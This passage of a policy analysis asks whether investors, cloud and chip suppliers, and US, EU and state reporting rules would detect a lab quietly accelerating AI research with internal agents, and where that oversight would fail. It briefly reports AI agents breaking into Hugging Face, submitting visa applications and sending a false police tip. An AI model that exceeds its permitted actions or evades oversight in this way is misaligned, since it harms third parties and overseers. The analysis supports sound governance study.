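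Anthropic could therefore double its planned capacity and go about two years without asking investors for more money, provided that somebody had the chips to rent. Over that period, it would be an exception to the claim that an accelerating lab must return to investors. Chip suppliers can still slow the company, but investors have already lost much of their ability to do so by withholding money.

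The claim fits OpenAI in 2025 better, since its costs were 2.6 times its revenue. But a lab in that position raises money often, and each new round looks like the last one. The lab depends on its investors, who still may not learn why it wants more money.

### A rough price for a secret acceleration

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, argues that a lab might conceal a very fast acceleration and gives one of the few public estimates of its cost, $10 billion to $100 billion. At $13 billion per gigawatt-year, that would rent 0.8 to 7.7 gigawatts for a year. Anthropic's cash would cover the $100 billion figure twice over.

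The estimate is very loose. The post first gets a range of $70 million to $2 trillion by holding training costs fixed and "naively extrapolating". It then takes $10 billion to $100 billion as somewhere in the middle on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the cost by the same amount. The midpoint on that scale is about $12 billion, so nearly all of the chosen range lies above it. The post opens with a warning that it may not meet readers' standards for rigour.

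The estimate still helps show how much money would attract attention. In 2025, a lab that needed $100 billion would have had to raise far more than OpenAI did in its March funding round, which the post puts at $40 billion. By the end of 2026, Anthropic could pay that much from cash it had raised for ordinary purposes.

### A warning or a reason to invest

Investors who noticed an acceleration might want more shares. In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), PitchBook, which analyses private markets, treated Anthropic's use of Claude to write more than 80% of its code as the strongest internal evidence for the value of its products. By September the share was above 90%, according to Financial Express. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. On that reading, investors were paying for the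 same self-improvement that might alarm an official.

The November share sale came close to a test of how investors respond. On 5 November the Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 10 November the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share and filed the amendment in which it said it had met its threshold. Eight days later it sold 980 million shares, instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each. They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading.

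Any fear those disclosures caused was too small to stop investors from paying more. But this doesn't prove that the disclosures attracted investors, who had other reasons to buy. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, technology shares were rising that morning, and the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion discussed in October.

Even worried shareholders would have little direct power. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the trust that elects a majority of the board serves Anthropic's public mission rather than shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to pace training and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the sale had strengthened the company's finances.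 That makes it easier for the company to keep his promise, but also to press ahead with training.

The law does little to encourage or protect warnings from investors. Private investors usually agree to keep a company's information confidential, and they have no general duty to tell officials that its research has sped up. SEC rules protect people who report possible breaches of securities law, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, but faster research is not in itself a breach.

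Once a company is listed, it must generally publish any important information it gives to selected investors, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Large shareholders may therefore learn less in private than they did before the listing. Anyone who does learn something important must not trade on it until it is public.

The company's own duty to disclose is also limited. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate a central rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. Under the stricter rules for registration statements, a company can be liable for leaving out required facts. A listed lab that had said nothing about the speed of its research might be able to stay silent for a while. Anthropic has less room to do so because it has told investors that it met the threshold, and a later statement that played down the acceleration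 could mislead them.

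## Whether cloud providers and chip suppliers would notice and speak up

A cloud provider knows things about a lab that investors don't, because it runs the machines the lab rents. It could warn an official of acceleration inside the lab only if its records changed, someone on its staff understood the change, and the company decided to speak. The evidence about the records is fairly good, but predictions about whether suppliers would understand them and speak up rest mostly on incentives and on how other industries have behaved.

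### What a provider's records contain

Cloud providers keep detailed records for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. Heim, Fist and colleagues worked out what these records contain from privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The first two columns below are based on their findings. The third applies those findings to the hypothetical lab, assuming it rents the 20,000 chips that it moved to research agents.

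| Record | Does the provider hold it? | What changes when the lab moves the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details, locations | Yes | Nothing |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | Nothing |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Some change, if the chips had been training a large model |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A shift from the pattern of training towards that of inference |
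| Code, data and training settings | No | The agents' instructions and results, which would settle the question |

Billing records are the hardest records for a customer to falsify, and they set an upper limit on how much computing the customer can have done. But a lab undergoing rapid self-improvement still rents the same chips for the same hours, so its bill doesn't change.

Cloud providers don't normally look at customers' code or data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes "confidential compute" services, offered by some providers, that aim to make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Such a service would hide what the research agents were working on, but not how many chips or how much power they used.

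Internet traffic might be a better clue. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world. Serving customers requires constant exchange, while research agents can do much of their work inside the lab's own systems. If the lab moved 10,000 of the 50,000 chips serving customers to research agents, outside traffic might drop by a fifth. But it might also drop if customers switched from short chats to long programming tasks, which take more computing for each word sent.

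Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, so they can measure that part of customer demand directly, but not Anthropic's own sales. None of them can see all the computing capacity Anthropic uses, because it rents from all three and from SpaceX. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers who split their purchases among several providers, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

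### Telling research agents from customers

Software can often infer what kind of job a chip is doing. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt that a commercial provider would do as well, because researchers had mostly created the labelled examples themselves, on a few types of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high if mistakes go to a regulator, since a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs a month would misjudge about 50.

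Some methods are also too slow to use on paying customers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a technique that identified inference with 87% to 93% accuracy but had an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%. If that overhead is all extra running time, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. The paper's own method uses routine chip readings. Its dataset has 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, but only 40 inference jobs, because the aim is to catch hidden training.

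*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes two detectors for checking what a customer says it is running. The first learns how the chip's electric current behaves during the declared work and flags anything different. The second learns from labelled examples of training. The first is closer to what an observer looking for acceleration needs, because it can be used without knowing in advance what the new work will look like. But the measurements were chosen to separate training from inference, so the detector might find nothing unusual if a lab declared inference and then gave the chips to research agents.

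This gap may widen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor offering a tool that measures the energy used by individual inference requests, although the necessary meters exist. It rates such monitoring as "speculative" for oversight.

A provider could still notice that a large training run had stopped. In the model used by Kimpson and colleagues, inference draws less power on average than training does, given the same share of peak capacity. The provider might therefore have seen power use fall when the hypothetical lab postponed its training run, and that drop would be unlikely to suggest that the lab was speeding up.

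### Would anyone understand the change?

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this kind of technical data, mainly to improve their service. An engineer who sees the usage pattern of 20,000 chips change is therefore probably looking for faults or wasted capacity. A sales manager knows the lab wants more chips, as it did last quarter. Neither has much reason to ask whether AI has sped up the lab's research.

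Egan and Heim's proposal would give someone that job. A know-your-customer check is a supplier's duty or practice of establishing who a customer is and what the purchase is for. They would require one for customers that rent enough compute to train a frontier model, and they hope it could warn governments of sudden advances in AI. The supplier would keep monitoring the customer after the first check and would look for warning signs such as:

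- a request for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models;
- purchases that exceed the expected scope of the stated project;
- usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training when the customer had declared deployment.

These signs would work better for an unknown company than for a frontier lab. Suppliers already know who OpenAI and Anthropic are, and a lab whose compute quadruples every year will keep making unusually large requests. The third sign is more promising, but only if the lab has stated a specific purpose. Moving chips from customers to research agents is consistent with a stated plan to "develop and serve AI models". A supplier would need the lab to declare how it splits its compute between customers, training and internal inference, and to explain any substantial change.

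Microsoft once had an unusually explicit reason to investigate rapid self-improvement at OpenAI. Under an agreement the two companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel verified a claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most valuable work. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Those rights covered models meant only for internal use, which cloud providers normally cannot ask to see.

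Microsoft would have lost money and access if the panel had verified OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI, so it had good reason to examine the evidence and try to show that the claim was wrong. But the panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and the agreement gave Microsoft no reason to reveal an acceleration that OpenAI was keeping quiet about. In April 2026 the two companies changed the terms so that OpenAI's payments continue to 2030 regardless of its technical progress, which removed most of Microsoft's financial reason to check.

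### What suppliers stand to lose

The largest suppliers earn a lot from the labs, and several also own shares in them. The table gives sums that the companies announced or the press reported. Later funding has changed some of the stakes.

| Supplier | Lab | Investment in the lab | What the lab agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27%, worth about $135 billion in October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
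| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by late 2024; another $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion to follow | More than $100 billion of cloud services over ten years |
| Google | Anthropic | $10 billion announced in April 2026, with up to $30 billion to follow, on top of earlier investments | Google's AI chips and cloud capacity |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | Chips, largely through cloud providers |
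| Nvidia and Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion and $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity using Nvidia chips |
| Oracle | OpenAI | No announced stake | About $300 billion of computing over five years |

Oracle owns no part of OpenAI, but its contract with OpenAI made up about two thirds of the revenue it had under contract in August 2025. Oracle would therefore take a large risk by reporting OpenAI to the government over something that might have an innocent explanation.

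A shareholder has a different reason to stay quiet, because it profits if the lab accelerates and investors approve, as they seemed to in November. If its report led officials to slow the lab, it would lose money even if nobody found out who had made the report.

Rivalry gives some suppliers a reason to speak up. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, while SpaceX rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and owns xAI. Either might gain if officials slowed Anthropic, but officials would have to consider whether a rival's warning was sincere. Google and xAI might also hesitate to speak up because officials could then question their own research. Cloud providers usually promise not to use customers' confidential information to compete with them, so the Google staff who can see Anthropic's usage can't simply ask a colleague at DeepMind what it means.

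These confidentiality terms also discourage voluntary reports to officials. They commonly allow disclosures required by law, and Heim and colleagues found that providers already share records in response to enforceable government requests. A legal duty to report would therefore protect a supplier that wanted to speak from a claim that it had broken its contract, as well as threatening punishment for silence.

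Lawyers might even advise a supplier not to analyse its data too closely, because a provider that detects an acceleration and stays silent could face awkward questions after an accident, while one that never looked can say it didn't know. Reporting a customer could hurt a provider's reputation with other customers, but the public would be much less forgiving if it had ignored signs of a disaster.

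### When silence is cheaper

A simple rule brings these incentives together. A supplier reports only if the expected penalty for silence exceeds the expected loss of business from speaking. In symbols, the condition is

pF > qL

where p is the chance that officials discover and punish the silence, F is the penalty, q is the chance that reporting costs the supplier the customer, and L is the profit it would then lose.

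As an invented example, suppose a provider earns $10 billion a year from a lab, 30% of it profit, and expects five more years of business. That is $15 billion in profit, so if speaking up carries a 20% chance of losing the lab as a customer, the expected loss is $3 billion. If the legal penalty for silence is $100 million and there is a 10% chance that officials impose it, the expected penalty is only $10 million. The penalty would have to exceed $30 billion to change the provider's decision.

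| Situation | Expected loss from reporting | Penalty needed at a 10% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Officials keep the report secret, so the chance of losing the lab falls to 1% | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| The report isn't secret, but the provider can rent the chips to someone else within three months | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Secret report and quick replacement | $7.5 million | $75 million |
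| The same, but the provider also owns 10% of the lab | $507.5 million | $5.1 billion |

The last row assumes that the lab is worth $1 trillion, that the report has a 10% chance of leading officials to act, and that their action would cut the lab's value by 5%. If officials acted, the provider's stake in the lab would lose $5 billion, so the expected loss from reporting is $500 million. Secrecy can protect a supplier from an angry customer, but it wouldn't prevent this loss.

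Speaking up is less risky during the current chip shortage than the starting case suggests, because a provider that loses one lab can probably find another tenant quickly. Long contracts also protect the provider, since the lab can't easily leave before they end. Both protections are weaker for a supplier that has borrowed heavily to build data centres for a single customer.

The rule assumes that a supplier cares only about money. But its executives might report because they fear what the lab is building, and an engineer who sees the data wouldn't personally lose $3 billion by reporting it. US law already rewards individuals for reporting financial crime. Egan and Heim point to a 2022 act that increased the rewards for successful tips about money laundering.

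### How banks report their customers

Banks have faced this problem for decades. US law requires them to report suspicious transactions to the government, protects them from lawsuits for doing so, and forbids them to warn the customer. The duty to report raises the expected penalty for staying silent, while immunity and secrecy reduce the harm banks can expect from reporting.

A legal duty to report isn't enough without enforcement. Egan and Heim describe how few banks complied with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, when regulators didn't enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. That sum was small for a large bank, so other banks probably reacted mainly to the sign that regulators had begun to enforce the law. Cloud providers might respond similarly to a first penalty, although a single lab matters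 far more to Oracle than a single depositor does to a bank.

Once banks have a strong reason to report, they may report too much. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury agency that collects them, had funding for 350 staff in the 2024 federal budget, according to Egan and Heim. That is about 13,000 reports per staff member, although other agencies use the reports too. Complying with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (April 2026) proposed to "fundamentally reform" what banks must do.

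Frontier AI would produce far fewer reports because it has few large customers. If five labs each had six suppliers and every supplier reported once a quarter, officials would receive 120 reports a year, which a small team could read. But most would show that a lab had grown quickly and wanted more chips, which officials already know. Reports on changes in how a lab used its chips would be more useful, but suppliers have the least reliable information about that.

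The ban on warning the customer also fits AI less well. It stops a suspected criminal from moving the money before the police can act, but officials often can't interpret a signal about an AI lab without the lab's explanation. They could keep the supplier's name secret and question the lab themselves, although a lab with only one large supplier might guess who had reported it.

### The rule the US proposed and the rule it adopted

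In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

Some companies that commented on an earlier version of the proposed rule feared high costs, while others said skilled attackers would get around the checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer rules "costly, burdensome" and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the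 rule as proposed but not final. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have done little to expose acceleration at a leading American lab, because it covered only foreign customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could have rented any amount of compute from American providers without triggering a report.

Commerce did adopt a different set of checks in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies from certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

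Two features of this rule would help detect acceleration. The first is that a supplier can no longer protect itself by declining to ask questions. Exporters must keep records of the customer checks that a foreign data centre carries out. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) instead describes the missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

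The rule can also apply when chips stay where they are and only their use changes. A foreign data centre, for example, must get permission to begin providing restricted access with chips it already has. But the rule covers changes of use that benefit a different company, so it would not cover the hypothetical lab's move in June, which changed only the kind of work the chips did. That move involved about 27 times as many chips as the rule's threshold.

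Suppliers will need new contracts before they can reliably get the details they now need about their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing agreements may not entitle them to this information. WilmerHale also questions whether the Commerce Department has the authority to impose every part of the rule, because the department earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill.

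### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a supplier's checks. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that the company had diverted chips.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times account of the official inquiry. Commerce Department agents reportedly investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which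 restricts the export of American technology to them. A listing is an administrative decision and doesn't prove the allegations.

Nvidia tightened its own checks as political pressure grew. In November it told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia also announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips, as Lau and colleagues report.

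The case is some evidence that a supplier's own checks can't replace official ones. Nvidia had a legal reason to care where its chips went, and its staff could visit the buildings and count the chips. Even so, about a year passed between the referral to the Justice Department and the listing. A supplier asked to judge whether a lab's research had accelerated would face a vaguer question, with no comparable law and nothing to count.

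### Labs that own their chips or data centres

Some labs have no outside cloud provider that could notice anything. Google designs its own AI chips, owns many of its data centres and runs Google DeepMind. It could give DeepMind's research agents the equivalent of another 20,000 H100s, about 0.5% of its fleet at the end of 2025, without signing a contract, paying an invoice or asking another company for permission.

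The remaining outsiders would see much less. Broadcom helps Google design its chips and TSMC manufactures them, so both would notice a larger order but not a change in how Google used its existing chips. An electricity utility would see roughly the same load. Google's cloud customers might find capacity scarcer, but that could happen in any busy quarter. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, which would notice if Google failed to deliver them but couldn't tell who was using them instead.

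Meta and xAI also own large fleets of chips, and some labs that mainly rent are taking more direct control of their hardware. Anthropic, for example, will start leasing Broadcom chips in 2027. The lenders behind that deal have no obvious need to know which jobs the chips are running, but whoever operates the building could still see its power use.

Heim and colleagues argue that a company providing its own compute should have the same duties as a cloud provider, so that it can't escape oversight by treating its computing as internal. Google's data centre division would then have to keep records on DeepMind as if it were a customer. Egan and Heim also suggest extending know-your-customer duties to large in-house fleets, but say the idea needs more research. Google's data centre staff would know far more about DeepMind's work than an outside cloud provider could. But they would be reporting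 on their own employer, so officials would need a way to check the records independently.

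## What government compute reporting rules would and would not show

Suppliers have little reason to volunteer a warning, so several governments require the labs themselves to report. Most of these rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or cluster capacity above which a law requires a report or other action. To test each rule, we can ask whether anything in the hypothetical lab's report would change after it moved 20,000 of its 100,000 chips to research agents in June.

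### The quarterly reports the US proposed in 2024

The US came closest to collecting compute figures regularly under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. The department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 but declined to name the companies that had to answer, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing the one-off survey with mandatory quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

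BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports, inspect company records and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that arms makers were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could develop the strongest models and how reliable those models were.

A company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

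- running a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the second threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

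Notices were due in the middle of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training and development activities, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, and other matters of safety or national security. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

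The quarterly notice would not have revealed the hypothetical lab's move. The lab had the same cluster afterwards, and research agents run models rather than train them, so their work doesn't count towards the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. If the lab's 25,000 agent chips are H100s working at 20% of their peak, they perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year, none of which the lab has to report. The lab also wouldn't have to report a thousand small experimental training runs of 10^23 operations each, even though they total 10^26, because the threshold applies to each run separately.

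The lab postponed a large training run to free some of the chips, which might have changed one entry in its notices. If an earlier notice had listed the run as planned, the next one would have given a later date or dropped it, and an official could have wrongly concluded that the lab was slowing down.

The follow-up questions were more promising. BIS wrote that they "must address, but may not be limited to" the four topics, and the first topic included activities related to "developing" models, which fairly describes what research agents do. An official who asked how many chips the agents used could probably have got an answer. But BIS listed no such question, and the officials quoted in FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers* defended the rule by citing safety, cyberattacks and foreign misuse, without mentioning the pace of research.

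Even if BIS had asked the right question, the answer could have taken months. If a lab had moved its chips on 1 July, the notice covering that quarter would not have been due until 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions that day, the lab could have replied as late as 14 November, four and a half months after the move.

Supporters and critics mostly argued about other things. Commerce said its earlier survey had shown that the information was "vital" for judging whether models were safe and secure. According to Axios, industry groups had objected to that earlier reporting because they thought government review would slow innovation. In TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said BIS was clearly within its mandate and the government needed to understand the country's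 AI capabilities. But he found the argument about foreign adversaries weaker, because they might also use models from other countries.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule. The reporting requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could revive it without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

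### Two labs, one report

Suppose two labs each have 150,000 H100s in a single cluster, and the 2024 rule is in force. Both use 50,000 chips for a large training run and 30,000 for experiments. Lab A uses another 10,000 to run research agents and 60,000 to serve customers. Lab B had the same split last quarter but has since moved 20,000 chips from serving customers to running research agents, tripling its research agents.

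| Field | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster capacity, operations per second | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Training run under way, operations | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Training run planned to start within six months | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Protection of model weights | Same measures | Same measures |
| Safety tests of the newest model | Same results | Same results |
| *Added field:* chip-hours used by research agents in the quarter | 21.6 million | 64.8 million |

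The first five fields come from the 2024 proposal and would be the same for both labs. The sixth is one number, which each lab could take from its own scheduling records. Over a 90-day quarter, 10,000 chips running continuously provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and 30,000 provide three times as many.

Even with the added field, an official would need Lab B's figure from the previous quarter to see a change, because a lab that had always used 30,000 chips for agents would report the same 64.8 million. More agents also don't always mean faster progress.

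Efficiency gains could make the field useless for telling the labs apart. If Lab B had instead made its agents need only a third as much computing, it could have run three times as many on its original 10,000 chips and reported 21.6 million chip-hours, the same as Lab A. Distinguishing the labs would then require a measure of the work done, such as the agent-workdays that OpenAI has published. Researchers have proposed that companies report both kinds of figures, but none of the rules below requires either.

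### The EU can ask, but has to know what to ask

The EU AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documents for the Commission. These documents include the number of operations used in training, how long training took, and how much energy the model consumed.

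All three figures describe how a company made a particular model, so they don't change when the hypothetical lab reassigns its chips. If its research sped up, the lab might train new models more often and send more notifications. But it would also release most of those models to customers, so the public would notice the more frequent releases too.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a lab keeps for its own researchers. The Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lab and the Commission could reasonably disagree about whether the Act covers a model that only writes code for the lab's next model.

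The Commission's strongest tool is its power to demand information, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, and it can test a model itself. It can also impose fines large enough to make a lab answer carefully. The maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

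The Commission might be able to use that power to ask how many chips run research agents and how that number has changed. A developer that must assess the risk of losing control of its models can hardly do so without knowing how many copies are working inside the company. But nothing in the routine paperwork would prompt the Commission to ask, and it would have to connect the question to a duty in the Act.

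An incident may prompt officials to ask questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research institute GovAI. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after such a notice. How far the follow-up goes therefore depends on the officials.

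### Three state laws that cover internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" they choose.

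The summary would show an acceleration only if the lab decided that the acceleration affected a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model evading its developer's control. A doubling of research speed is not one of these, so the hypothetical lab could write in March that its internal models run on restricted systems and are unlikely to escape, and truthfully send the same paragraph in September.

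A careful lab would probably write more, because giving research agents five times as many chips creates more chances for an agent to evade control and more work for the people watching them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab that described its agents as a small pilot would take a legal risk. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and the law doesn't require the lab to give a number.

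Outsiders can't check the summaries because they are confidential. Lawmakers had planned to make internal-use risk assessments public, but amendments replaced them with private summaries to the state, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. One advantage of confidentiality is that a lab may tell an official things it would leave out of a public document.

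Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but only very serious events qualify. GovAI notes that when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the mandatory reporting threshold. A speedup in a lab's research that involves no breach and no victim falls much further below it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and also covers large developers' internal use, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. To the extent that Illinois' version, SB 315, copies California's duties, it leaves the same gap, because a summary of risks need not include the amount of compute behind them.

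*Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is harsher in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient". The group has a point, because even if a summary did reveal an acceleration, SB 53 would not let the Office of Emergency Services order the lab to slow down.

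The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Woodhouse, Birnbaum and Lowenkron in *Trump signs order seeking to limit state-level AI regulation via lawsuits*. Congress had been reluctant to help him, with the Senate voting 99–1 that July against a pause on such laws. California's law also lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead, if the state designates that standard as equivalent. Developers would still have to submit the summaries on internal use, which are the part of the law most relevant to acceleration.

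### What Washington required in October 2026

In early October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by requiring AI companies to disclose and fix such incidents, according to an Axios report relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force reportedly called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement.

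For now, the reporting "requirement" is best read as strong political pressure, because the official documents don't go as far as the headlines. On 16 October the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. In the NSA's notice (2026), the agencies only "advise" organisations, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten practices as voluntary, including the one about notifying the government. A day later Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

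Even a binding version of the guidance would address a different problem. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The hypothetical lab's agents were doing the research they had been told to do, so the lab would have no incident to report, however fast they worked.

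Incident reports could still provide an indirect clue, because more agents have more opportunities to misbehave. If a lab tripled its agents and their rate of misbehaviour stayed the same, two near-misses in one quarter might become six in the next. But the count could also rise because the lab improved its monitoring, or stay flat despite more agents because it improved its safeguards. The reports can also be slow. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

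One bill in Congress addresses self-improvement much more directly. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report several kinds of information to the Commerce Department, including evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems", according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If the evidence showed that a model could improve itself autonomously, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. Clayton's remarks in October imply that no such duty was yet in force.

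The word "autonomously" could exclude the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which came mainly from AI assisting researchers. A lab could also miss an acceleration, as Anthropic has admitted it might, and truthfully report that it had discovered nothing. Because the bill covers what a model can do, a lab might report the ability once and then not report an increase from 5,000 to 50,000 chips running that model. Even so, this is the only measure here that explicitly covers acceleration, so an official might learn of one from a lab's report.

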